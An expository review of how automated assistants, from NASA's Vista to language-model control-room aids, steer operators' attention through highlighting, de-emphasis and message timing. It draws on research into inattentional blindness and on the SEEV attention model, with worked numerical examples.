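# Attention management by AI assistants in time-critical work: salience, noticing and delayed action

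## When is displayed information not perceived?

Attention management is the use of an automated system to influence what an operator looks at, and in what order, while monitoring something that can go wrong. The operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a plant operator or an emergency clinician. The system, or assistant, may be anything from a fixed rule that ranks alarms to a language model that summarises a patient's record. Operators do time-critical work, in which the right action loses value the longer it is delayed. If an assistant puts a red box around one reading, the others stay on the screen, but the box can change which readings the operator takes in, and when. Much of what researchers know about this comes from automation older than today's AI models.

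In a hypothetical case, a nurse in an emergency department watches one monitor for four patients. The assistant has ranked patient 2 as the most likely to deteriorate, which may well be correct, and has framed that patient's heart rate in red. Over six minutes, patient 4's systolic blood pressure falls from 118 to 84. The number is on the screen the whole time, in the same grey digits as before. The nurse adjusts patient 2's drip, looks back at the framed heart rate, answers a colleague's question, and gets to patient 4 nine minutes after the fall began.

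*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a similar experiment. Ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube, to a target inside a model cadaver. Some saw the plain camera picture, while others saw it with the outlines of arteries and optic nerves drawn over it. Without telling them, the experimenters had left a screw in the model and draped an optic nerve into the sinus, a serious complication. The group with the overlay navigated more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 in the group with the plain picture. Those counts depend on how the question was asked, since only 4 of all 32 participants reported anything unusual before the experimenters named specific findings. The counts also don't show how soon anyone noticed, so they are relevant to the nurse's failure to notice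 but not to the nine minutes.

### The steps between display and action

A reading helps a patient only if it is available, meaning that the operator could read it on the display now, and the operator then looks at it, notices it, understands it and acts on it. Information counts as perceived only once the operator has noticed it and taken it in. Adams and Pew made a similar distinction in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990). They reserved the term "situational awareness" for the pilot's actual working knowledge and did not apply it to what the instruments showed, reasoning that awareness belongs to people rather than to their surroundings.

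*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a more recent framework for people who oversee AI systems in high-risk work. It names three preconditions for successful monitoring. Information availability means that the relevant evidence is accessible, observable and timely. Information detection means that the overseer notices that evidence and can distinguish it from other information. Information interpretation means that the overseer weighs the evidence correctly and so judges how likely and how severe the problem is. Intervention has two further preconditions. The overseer must have the authority, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation to act, and a workable action must exist at that moment.

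| Step | What failure looks like at the nurse's monitor | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The cuff has slipped off, or the pressure is on another page, and the screen shows no current value | Information availability |
| Looked at | The value is on the screen, but the nurse's eyes stay on patient 2 | Information detection |
| Noticed | The nurse's eyes rest on "84" and the nurse could not say afterwards what the number was | Information detection |
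| Understood | The nurse registers 84 and puts it down to a badly fitted cuff | Information interpretation |
| Acted on | The nurse knows that patient 4 is in trouble but has no free hands, or must wait for a doctor's order | Capability and feasibility of intervention |

The match is not exact, because Gaube and colleagues do not treat looking as a separate step. A nurse who never looked at the number and a nurse who looked at it without taking it in both fail at detection. A designer would want to know which happened, because moving the number to a better spot might help the first nurse but do little for the second. Eye-tracking experiments have found people like the second nurse, whose gaze rests on something they then fail to report. Looking also doesn't always come before noticing, since an operator can notice a tone, or a flicker at the edge of vision, before looking near its source.

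Another difference is that the framework concerns watching an AI system for faults, while the nurse is watching patients. Some jobs combine the two tasks. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example of air traffic control, the controller judges each conflict alert or suggested route while keeping aircraft apart. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on paper in four domains, which tests whether people can use it to describe a job but not whether they then notice more.

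A late or missing action seldom reveals which step failed. In a simulation that Hults and colleagues review, 26 of 40 nursing students looked at the vital signs of a patient going into shock but did not deal with the problem. The reviewers count this as a failure to notice, but students could have behaved the same way if they had read the numbers without grasping their meaning, or had grasped it and not known what to do. Adams and Pew explain that understanding is a separate difficulty because an event has significance only in light of what the pilot already knows about the aircraft and the flight, and recalling that knowledge takes effort.

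Every step can add delay. Noticing time is the part of the delay between an event appearing on the display and the operator noticing it. An event is a miss if the operator never notices it or notices it too late for useful action, and the miss rate is the share of events that are missed. The nurse's nine minutes include noticing time, but also the time spent on the drip and the colleague's question.

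### Why salience is relative

Salience is how strongly an item draws attention compared with what surrounds it. *Visual Salience* (Itti, 2007) defines it as the quality that makes some items stand out from their neighbours, and *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (Borji, Tavakoli and Bylinskii, 2018) likewise defines it relative to neighbouring parts of an image. By these definitions, highlighting one item lowers the salience of all the others. When the red frame appears around patient 2's heart rate, patient 4's blood pressure becomes less prominent even though its own digits haven't changed. Only experiments can show how large the drop is and whether it delays the operator.

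Even red does not stand out in every setting. In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) had 18 students watch the map display of a command system that the army had already fielded, and report any change they saw. In one kind of change, the symbol for one type of vehicle or unit became the symbol for another. The students reported this change more slowly at the centre of the map than near its edge when the symbol was red, but more quickly at the centre when it was yellow. The map had red lettering and red lines near its centre, and Durlach and Chen suspected that these made the details of a red symbol harder to pick out. They based this explanation on inspecting the map afterwards and did not test it with another map.

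Changes that happen at the same time compete for attention, as colours do. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, another study of a military map, participants noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when two others happened with it. They noticed all three simultaneous changes on only 37% of occasions. Salience is also only one of several influences on attention. *Attune* (2026), a paper on people who supervise robots, lists it alongside the expectation of seeing something in a place, the value of looking there and the effort of shifting attention there.

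### Inattentional blindness and change blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. About half miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

A failure to notice something counts as inattentional blindness only if the thing was unexpected. People who know that something odd might turn up will spare some attention for it, and Hults and colleagues call this divided attention instead. The surgeons with the overlay are therefore not a clear case, because a surgeon who spotted the screw had reason to look for more. The reviewers concede that the distinction does not matter to the patient. It may still matter to a hospital, because tests of attention and memory predict who does well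 when dividing attention but hardly predict who notices the truly unexpected, so hiring people who score well on these tests may not reduce inattentional blindness.

Inattentional blindness also occurs in surveillance tasks. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, gave a closed-circuit television monitoring task to 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians. Questionnaires afterwards showed that 66% of participants had missed a conspicuous, continuing event in the area they were attending to. The figure rose to 79% when the event was unrelated to their task. The study did not involve an AI assistant.

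Psychologists disagree about how much people perceive of the things they say they missed. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, flashed a cross on participants' screens and asked which arm was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared to one side, and 28.6% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to choose which side the line had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Further experiments in the series found that people tend to answer "no" when unsure. Yes-or-no questions therefore probably overstate misses, and inattention may weaken awareness without abolishing it. The result is for the group as a whole and doesn't show that any particular participant perceived the line. It also offers little reassurance about the nurse watching a monitor, because nobody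 asks the nurse to guess which patient has changed.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in a scene, typically because something diverts attention or interrupts the view as the change happens. For example, a symbol on a map may turn from yellow to red just as a message window over the map closes, and an observer who looks back at the map sees nothing unusual. Durlach and Chen tested this situation with students who occasionally had to send a text message or run a calculation in windows that covered part of the map. The students noticed only about half of the symbol changes that happened during such a task or just as it ended, although the map never held more than two symbols.

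The students missed these changes even though they knew which kinds to look for and had no other standing duty. Durlach and Chen also found that students took about 1.5 to 3.5 seconds to respond to changes in the symbols, excluding these interrupted trials, and just under 8 seconds to respond to a rise in a small message counter. The students were new to the system and some of the changes would not happen in a real battle, so the figures are better evidence about eyesight and attention than about how soldiers would perform.

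Research on naval displays has produced similar results. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) used a task modelled on the work of ships' command crews, with eight objects of interest on the display. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify the object that had changed. On 15% of the trials, they made three wrong choices and from then on did no better than chance. An assistant can itself cause such an interruption if it announces one event in a window that opens while another event is taking place.

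### Emphasis, de-emphasis and suppression

An assistant can make information more or less prominent while leaving all of it readable. It can change an item's colour, brightness, size or position on the screen, or move it up or down a list. It can raise or lower an alarm's priority, replace a siren with a silent icon, or mention a finding in the first line of a summary instead of the last.

Current designs use several of these at once. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) recommends using visual hierarchy, spatial organisation and colour to emphasise the data that matter most to each operator's role. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) describes a simulated drone mission in which an eye tracker followed the commander's gaze. If the commander was looking elsewhere when something crucial happened, such as the loss of a drone, the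 system showed a warning message, changed colours and flashed a red box. One version also added sound. If the commander was already looking at the event, the system did nothing. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) lets a learning algorithm choose when to highlight information. For crowded scenes such as operating theatres, *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026) instead proposes fading whatever a person has stared at for too long.

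That last proposal is a form of de-emphasis, which means making an item less prominent while leaving it on the display. Dimming an item, moving it down a list, lowering its alarm priority and making its alert quieter all do this. Suppression means removing the item from the operator's normal view. An alarm study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the United States regulator, put both suppression and dynamic prioritisation, a form of de-emphasis, under the heading "availability". But only suppression takes an item out of the available information, since an operator can still read a demoted alarm. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes an aid that, after a plant shuts down, highlights the unusual alarms "without taking away any information", so the ordinary alarms become less salient only by comparison.

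An item that designers meant only to de-emphasize can end up suppressed in practice. If a case drops to fortieth place in a list and the screen shows twenty rows, the operator cannot read it without scrolling. If a language model leaves a laboratory result out of its summary, the result is still in the patient's record, but a doctor who reads only summaries will never see it. The difference between de-emphasis and suppression matters most after a false negative, when the assistant has wrongly classed an important item as unimportant. If the item is suppressed, the operator has to search for it without any sign on the display that it exists. If it is only de-emphasized, the operator may still notice it, and the chance of that depends on the factors described above.

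Assistants should still help operators manage displays. Adams and Pew put the number of gauges and instruments in a conventional airliner cockpit at up to 400. If a pilot read them one after another at half a second each, a full round would take 200 seconds, and a change at a random moment would go unread for 100 seconds on average. Pilots are trained to skip some instruments, but someone or something still has to choose what to skip. EPRI Journal lists the consequences of alarm overload in control rooms as omitted alarms, late detection and extra workload, which are the same faults that people fear from a bad assistant. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a study in a simulated command centre, cues triggered by the commander's gaze improved mission performance.

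Adams and Pew argue that to notice an event usefully, a pilot must interrupt the current task long enough to judge how much the event matters, then find the way back into that task. Deciding what to attend to is hardest when two urgent tasks compete, which is also when the pilot has the least time to decide. When they wrote, computer screens were replacing the old gauges and taking over much of this work. Pilots had mixed feelings about the change. One said that the workload in the older cockpits was high but "you were always aware of what's going on".

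## How does an assistant decide what to make prominent?

An assistant that highlights only some readings needs a rule for ranking them. An abnormal reading is not always worth an operator's time, because the operator may already know about it or may do the same thing whether or not they read it. In the early 1990s, researchers from NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell built a system called Vista for the flight engineers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, used Vista to work out how much a reading is worth to the person who has to act.

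They began from a result in decision theory that someone who reasons perfectly and has unlimited time can never expect to do worse by receiving more information, provided they give nothing up to get it. The Shuttle's readings had already reached the computer, so nothing had to be given up to show them. Any reason to show fewer readings, or to make some less prominent, had to come from the limits of the people reading them, who need time to read and who make mistakes when they try to take in too much at once.

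### From sensor readings to a choice of action

The Shuttle used two large engines, the Orbital Maneuvering System, to enter orbit and change it. If a problem appeared during a firing, or burn, the flight engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Stopping too soon could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed and force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Before Vista, the engineers made this decision from one cluttered screen that covered both engines and three banks of smaller thrusters, and they had to call up more screens to see trends.

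*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes how the second version, Vista-II, processed the same data. The program sorted each sensor value into a category such as low, nominal or high and entered it in a belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It then used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible fault was. The network allowed for broken sensors, since a low reading from one of the two pressure sensors on the helium tank might mean that the tank was losing pressure or only that the sensor had failed.

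To get from faults to actions, Vista needed utilities, which are numbers that express how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz and Barry write the utility as u(a, H, t), the value of taking action a after a delay t when the engine is in state H. In a time-critical task, this value falls as t grows. The expected utility of an action is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

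EU(a, t) = Σ p(H | evidence) × u(a, H, t)

Vista-II compared four actions: continuing the burn, stopping it, and switching to either of two backup configurations. The team obtained the utilities by surveying all the flight controllers responsible for monitoring these burns. These utilities largely expressed the controllers' "gut feeling" about the right response to each fault. The program used different sets of utilities for different situations, such as critical and non-critical burns.

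### Expanding panels

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe an earlier prototype that used the fault probabilities to rearrange the screen. Each propulsion system had its own panel. When the probability that the left engine was normal fell below a threshold, a button for that engine turned red and its panel grew to show more detail. The prototype also listed the possible faults twice, once by likelihood and once by likelihood multiplied by the harm that delay would cause. An unlikely fault could therefore top the second list if it would quickly do great damage.

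The panels kept the same relative positions as they grew and shrank, so an engineer who wanted the right engine's data always knew where to look. Engineers could also open any panel by hand, whatever the program had chosen, which mattered because a shrunken panel showed only a summary of its readings.

Vista-II let engineers set the fault probability at which the detailed diagnosis would appear, and a higher one at which the program would stop updating it. The team added this freeze because some faults at first produce a convincing pattern of readings and later resemble a different fault. But if the first diagnosis was wrong, freezing it would keep the wrong fault prominent while contrary evidence arrived.

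### The expected value of revealed information

Thresholds on fault probabilities do not account for whether a reading would help the engineer decide. Horvitz and Barry therefore proposed the expected value of revealed information (EVRI), which compares the action an expert would choose after seeing a reading with the one they would choose without it.

Let D be the data on display, e some additional data, and F all the evidence the computer has. Let best(D) be the action with the highest expected utility for someone who knows only D, and let U(a) be the expected utility of action a calculated from all the evidence F. Then:

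EVRI(e) = U(best(D + e)) − U(best(D))

The computer predicts what the expert would do with partial information, but it uses all the information it has to estimate how good that choice would be. If seeing more data would not change the expert's action, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is zero.

Suppose an engineer can only halt or continue a burn, and a worrying pressure reading means either a leak or a sensor fault. The utilities are as follows.

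| Action | If there is a leak | If a sensor is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the burn | 80 | 60 |
| Continue the burn | 0 | 100 |

The core display gives a leak probability of 0.2. Halting has an expected utility of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64, and continuing has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the engineer should continue. The computer has further readings that raise the probability to 0.6. The expected utility of halting is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72, and that of continuing is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Revealing the further readings changes the best action from continuing to halting, and their EVRI is 72 − 40 = 32.

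EVRI can also be negative when the assistant reveals only part of the remaining evidence. Suppose all the evidence together gives a leak probability of 0.25, so continuing is worth 75 and halting 65. If the assistant shows one alarming reading without the ones that explain it away, the engineer might raise their estimate to 0.5 and halt needlessly. That reading would have an EVRI of −10 even though it was accurate.

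### Reading time and less expert users

EVRI treats reading as instantaneous. The net version, NEVRI, includes the time t(D) that the engineer needs to read the data D:

NEVRI(e) = U(best(D + e), t(D + e)) − U(best(D), t(D))

In the example, suppose that the value of halting during a leak falls by 2 points for every second the engineer spends on the further readings, and that the other utilities stay the same. If the readings take 5 seconds, halting during a leak is worth 70 instead of 80, the expected utility of halting falls from 72 to 66, and NEVRI is 26. If they took 27 seconds, halting would no longer have any benefit when the engineer finished, so displaying them would achieve nothing.

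Both measures assume an expert who draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. The expected value of displayed information, or EVDI, replaces this expert with a model of the actual user. Here p(a | D) is the probability that the user takes action a after seeing D:

EVDI(e) = Σ p(a | D + e) × U(a, t(D + e)) − Σ p(a | D) × U(a, t(D))

Suppose that 10% of trainees would halt the burn after seeing the core display, and that 50% would halt it if they also saw the further readings. Ignoring reading time, the core display has an expected value of 0.1 × 72 + 0.9 × 40 = 43.2, and the fuller display has an expected value of 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 40 = 56. The EVDI is therefore 12.8, much less than the 32 for an expert, because half of the trainees would still continue the burn.

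Those percentages are hard to find. To model what a trainee would believe, Horvitz and Barry asked experienced trainers to take the expert belief network and remove the distinctions that trainees miss. They then tried two ways of predicting actions from those beliefs. One assumed that trainees choose the action that seems best to them, and the other assumed only that trainees are more likely to choose an action the better it seems. They worried about how much work such models require. They preferred EVRI for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and expected EVDI to be more useful in training.

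### How EVRI sets highlighting

Horvitz and Barry suggest that an assistant could use these measures to show only the smallest set of readings that would lead an expert to the best action. This saves reading time, but unless engineers ask for more, they see mainly the evidence for the assistant's own conclusion. Horvitz and Barry consider it more cautious to leave all the data on the screen and highlight some of it. The assistant calculates the value of revealing each reading as if the engineer could not see it, and gives readings with higher values a stronger colour. Alternatively, it highlights only a set number of top-ranked readings, and that number can depend on how much data there is and how urgent the situation has become.

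The result depends on the accuracy of the model. Suppose that the correct leak probability on all the evidence is 0.6, as before, but the assistant's belief network gives 0.3. The calculated expected value is then 66 for halting and 70 for continuing. Since the best action appears not to change, EVRI is zero and the assistant doesn't highlight the decisive reading. This is a false negative, and if the engineer continues the burn as a result, the expected loss is 32 points. In this example the best action changes at a probability of one third. An estimate of 0.35 would have produced only a faint highlight, because the calculated EVRI would have been 2.

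An assistant that uses EVRI can leave a change in risk unhighlighted even when its model is right. If new readings raise the probability of a leak from 0.05 to 0.3, continuing the burn is still the best action, so their EVRI is zero. An engineer might still want to know that the probability had risen sixfold and that one more bad reading would justify halting the burn.

Testing readings one at a time causes another problem. Suppose that both helium sensors read low, and that together they raise the leak probability to 0.6, while either alone would raise it to 0.5. If the assistant hides the first reading in its calculation, the second is still enough to justify halting, so it assigns the first no value. The same happens when it hides the second, so it highlights neither. The calculation assumes that the engineer has read everything else on the display, which is risky, given that the surgeons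 overlooked a screw in plain view. Horvitz and Barry also allow related readings to be evaluated as a group, which would solve the problem for these two sensors but still assumes that the engineer has read everything outside the group.

### How far NASA tested Vista

Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It showed ranked faults and recommended actions, but highlighting based on EVRI existed only in a prototype of Vista-III, which Horvitz and Barry expected NASA to certify within the following year. They report that experts and trainees were "enthusiastic" about the evolving system. Barry and colleagues report that the probabilities and utilities worked extremely well in tests of the program. This evidence doesn't come from a controlled trial comparing engineers with and without the highlighting, so it doesn't show whether highlighting helped anyone notice a fault sooner.

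Horvitz and Barry acknowledged that the models behind the advice could be incomplete or inaccurate. They wanted future systems to estimate how reliable their own diagnoses were and to recognise when a human was likely to understand the situation better. They also looked to psychologists to find out how much clutter delays people, what colour highlighting achieves, and how much a constantly changing layout hinders operators.

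### Risk scores and attention routing in cyber operations

Many later assistants use a simpler rule and rank items by a learned risk score. They are common in security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI methods from 2015 to 2026 for filtering, prioritising and grouping such alerts and adding context to them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the riskiest cases go to a human and the rest are automated, with the split based on the AI model's own confidence or uncertainty. It cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts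 a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

A risk score measures something different from EVRI. In the Shuttle example, a leak with a probability of 0.9 would top a risk ranking even if the engineer had already decided to halt after seeing the core display, when more evidence of the leak would have an EVRI of zero. A leak with a probability of 0.3 would also get some prominence under a risk ranking, but none under EVRI. Ranking by risk therefore draws attention to things the operator already knows, but it is less likely to leave a growing danger unhighlighted just because the best action hasn't yet changed.

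Conklin and colleagues object that ranking by risk assumes a reviewer who always has the same attention to spare. Their example is a submarine fire control technician who tracks other vessels, plans the use of weapons and, in their proposal, would also watch a security display covering nearly a thousand computers and other devices. They propose estimating how busy the technician is from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked contacts, a torpedo in the water, or three manoeuvres within an hour, for example, would each count as high load. The system would use this estimate and the risk of each case to decide whether to handle the case itself and log it, show the technician the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, show all of the reasoning, or, if the submarine can communicate, send the case to a team ashore.

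The aim is to use the technician's limited attention for the most valuable reviews. The busier the technician is, the more important an alert must be before the system shows it. But an intrusion would do the most damage when the technician is busiest, such as during a shallow passage through crowded waters. The proposal therefore treats exposure to attack separately from workload. Open communication links lower the threshold for showing an alert, and high workload raises it only for alerts of little value. When both exposure and workload are high, the decision depends on how important the alert is and whether help is available from ashore.

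The design would hide some cases from the technician as well as highlight others. Conklin and colleagues want the system to keep every hidden case for later audit and to make the technician review a sample at intervals. They have not tested the design with operators, and they present the link between a submarine's circumstances and how well its crew reviews cases as a hypothesis. The proposal excludes the volume of non-cyber alerts as a sign of workload, partly because an attacker might influence alert volume, yet the description of the system includes alert volume among its inputs. An attacker who could flood the display might therefore make the technician appear busy and raise the threshold for showing low-value alerts.

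Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Conklin and colleagues, studied how analysts in a live security operations centre used language models. They found that analysts used the models more to make sense of a case and gather context than to reach a final verdict. The study recommended that assistants present evidence instead of recommendations.

### When is a spoken message worth its delay?

A highlight appears at once, but a spoken warning takes time. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver merging onto a motorway. At the paper's assumed rate of 0.3 seconds a word, "Slow down!" takes about 0.6 seconds, but the driver, not knowing why, may brake too hard. An 11-word sentence that also mentions the car entering from the right takes 3.3 seconds, by which time it may be too late.

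One assistant chooses when to speak, on what topic, how long the message should be, and how many words the listener should need before starting to act. A learning algorithm rewards it for success at the task and penalises it for talking. The assistant can give an instruction first and the reason afterwards, so that the listener starts moving before the sentence ends. As with the net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI), additional information has to be worth the delay it causes.

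In a simulated spacecraft landing, the assistant succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 22% for a version trained as if people understood and reacted instantly. In simulated driving, the rates were 93% and 28%. Most of this improvement came from accounting for the time taken to speak. A version that accounted for speaking time but ignored the listener's reaction time scored 94% in landing and 87% in driving, which was not significantly worse than the full assistant. Longer messages helped slightly in driving, where the simulated driver continued the instructed action for longer after hearing them, but made no difference to the success rate in landing.

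All the listeners were simulated, and a language model estimated how much of each message a person would understand after each word. When the listeners' reaction delay rose from two time steps to three (roughly 0.9 seconds at the assumed speaking rate), an assistant trained on a range of shorter and longer delays never succeeded at the landing task. One trained for that specific delay succeeded 11% of the time. If real operators react more slowly than the simulated listeners, an assistant's good timing in simulation may be of little use to them.

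Too much obvious advice can also make people stop listening later. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models this using each user's engagement, defined as the probability that they follow the assistant's advice. Every redundant piece of advice reduces engagement by 30%, so a fully engaged user falls to about 17% after five in a row. Engagement rises again when advice corrects a mistake, or when the user makes a mistake without advice. The assistant tries to maximise correct decisions over the long run, so it sometimes withholds advice to keep the user engaged.

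In an illustrative simulation of 100 decisions, 91% were correct under this policy, compared with 85% under constant advice and 77% with no advice. In a broader set of simulations with the same default settings, its lead over constant advice was only 3 percentage points. When simulated users were right no more than 80% of the time on familiar tasks, the best policy was to advise them every time. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people, and they assumed that the assistant's advice was always correct. They also measured success by the accuracy of decisions, with no penalty for making them late.

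### Language models in control rooms

Language models can take over the choice of what to show when they answer an operator's questions, name priorities or, as in medicine, write summaries. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read 31 live measurements from an experimental reactor testbed. The assistant correctly attributed a lack of power to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment. It also told operators to monitor four heater temperatures and the ratio of power to flow. Such a list can direct attention as a highlight does, but the language model produces it without an explicit calculation like EVRI that an engineer could check. The demonstration concerned the quality of the model's output, so it does not show that operators using the assistant would notice other changes sooner.

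Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, put tighter limits on the language model in an assistant for electricity grid control rooms. An operator asks a question in ordinary language and the model selects an analysis tool, but separate software runs the tool and inserts every number into the answer. The designers optimised for safe and traceable answers. In 1,416 benchmark runs across four language models, the software never let through an unapproved action or a number without a source. The numbers can still come from the wrong analysis, because the model selects the tool. The main model selected the right tool in 96.5% of 590 runs, so in about one run in 29 the operator would have risked seeing an analysis other than the one they needed. The results all come from these benchmark runs, which did not measure operators'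 attention.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant for nuclear control rooms that estimates the chance of human error and uses it to decide when to intervene. The assistant simulates how an operator would work through a procedure on the screen and flags the risky parts, such as a sequence that requires 11 consecutive interactions. It can then suggest a shortcut or ask for confirmation. One component needs up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, which is a long time if the plant is changing quickly. The paper reports recruiting three graduate students but later refers to six participants. It compares the simulated operator with the students' recorded behaviour and workload ratings, which tests how well the assistant predicts human performance but not whether it improves that performance.

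*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 92 volunteers, most of them young and with a background in chemical engineering, worked in a simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. They were divided into four groups of 23 with different combinations of alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and AI support. One group received every alarm as usual, while another received only critical alarms. Comparing these two groups gives direct evidence of how filtering affects the people who rely on it.

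## How does lower salience delay a response?

An operator looks at one part of a display at a time. If an assistant makes one item more prominent, the operator tends to look at it more often and at everything else less often. When something changes elsewhere on the screen, the operator then takes longer to look at it and responds later, or too late to help.

### The SEEV model

SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value, is a model of how people who monitor several sources of information divide their looks between them. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, NASA's software for simulating people at work in places such as cockpits. They give the formula as:

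P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

AOI stands for area of interest, which could be a dial, a window or one patient's readings. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the lowercase letters are weights that set how strongly each property affects where the operator looks. Effort has a minus sign because people look less often at places that are harder to reach.

| Term | Meaning | Scoring in MIDAS |
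|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How strongly an event in the area draws attention | 1 for a change with no added brightness, 2 if it gets brighter, 3 if it also moves, 4 if it flashes |
| Effort (EF) | The work of moving the eyes or head there from where they rest now | The angle divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy (EX) | How often the operator expects something to change there | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, for none, low, moderate or high |
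| Value (V) | How much the information matters to the operator's tasks | The importance of each task times the area's relevance to it, added up |

The model uses an area's rate of change as a stand-in for expectancy. A light plane's attitude indicator shows pitch and roll. In turbulence, its horizon line moves all the time, so the pilot expects changes and checks it often. During a controlled descent, the altimeter falls at a constant rate, so the pilot expects nothing new from it.

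To show how value works, Gore and colleagues give avoiding a collision an importance of 0.8 and keeping speed and heading an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.5. The navigation display has no relevance to avoiding a collision and a relevance of 0.4 to keeping speed and heading, so its value is 0.08.

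The sum can exceed 1, although the notation suggests a probability. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010) explain in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* that the chance of the eyes moving to an area depends on how its score compares with the others. If staying put scores 2 and moving to the only other area also scores 2, the eyes have a 50% chance of moving.

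The same calculation applies to the nurse watching four patients. The scores below are invented, and all four weights are 1. The nurse is looking at patient 2, whose heart rate the assistant has framed in red.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Chance of the next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Patients 1, 3 and 4 (each) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16.7% |

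Without the frame, patient 2 would have a salience of 0.2 and a score of 1.6, and each of the other patients would have a 20% chance of getting the next look. The frame therefore reduces patient 4's chance by a sixth without changing patient 4's own score. To calculate shares of looking over a longer period, the model draws the next look at random using these chances, recalculates the effort from the new position, and draws again. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, put the maximum pace at about three draws a second.

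### How expectancy and value offset low salience

Because SEEV adds its terms, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose the assistant also dims patient 4's readings, reducing their salience from 0.2 to 0. Patient 4's score drops to 0.6, and the chance that the next look goes to patient 4 drops to 13%. If a colleague then mentions that patient 4 may be bleeding, the value of those readings might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The score would then be 1.0 and the chance would return to 20%, where it was before the assistant framed or dimmed anything.

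Gore and colleagues argue that only expectancy and value should guide an operator's eyes. They call salience and effort "nuisance variables", except where a designer has made the valuable sources salient, as an assistant does when it highlights the right item. When the assistant fails to highlight the item that matters (a false negative), salience draws the operator's eyes away from it, and only expectancy and value can bring them back. Skilled operators may cope better, since Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria cite evidence that experts' scanning is closer to the optimum than less skilled people's. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, which applies SEEV to anaesthetists in a simulated intubation, describes a version that predicts looking from expectancy and value alone, with the weights for salience and effort set to zero.

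Low salience reduces attention to rare events the most because operators don't expect them. Suppose patient 4 has been stable for hours and the nurse expects no change, so expectancy is 0 instead of 0.3. Dimming then lowers patient 4's score from 0.5 to 0.3, a drop of 40%. With the original expectancy, the same dimming lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, a drop of only 25%. Value can still compensate, but only if the nurse already considers those readings important.

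The model adds expectancy and value, which Gore and colleagues acknowledge departs from traditional decision theory, and this affects the result. If the model multiplied them, value would not draw the nurse's eye to a reading that the nurse never expected to change, and only salience would.

### From fewer looks to longer delays

A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how a smaller share of looks delays noticing. An operator watches ten areas that draw attention equally. Each look takes 2 seconds and is independent of the ones before it. An event appears in one area, and the operator has 30 seconds, or 15 looks, to see it. If p is the chance that a look goes to the event's area, the operator needs 1/p looks on average to reach it, and the chance that all 15 looks go elsewhere is (1 − p)¹⁵.

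| Situation | Chance per look (p) | Average time to look at the event | Missed after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten areas have a weight of 1 | 1/10 | 20 seconds | 21% |
| Another area has a weight of 11 | 1/20 | 40 seconds | 46% |
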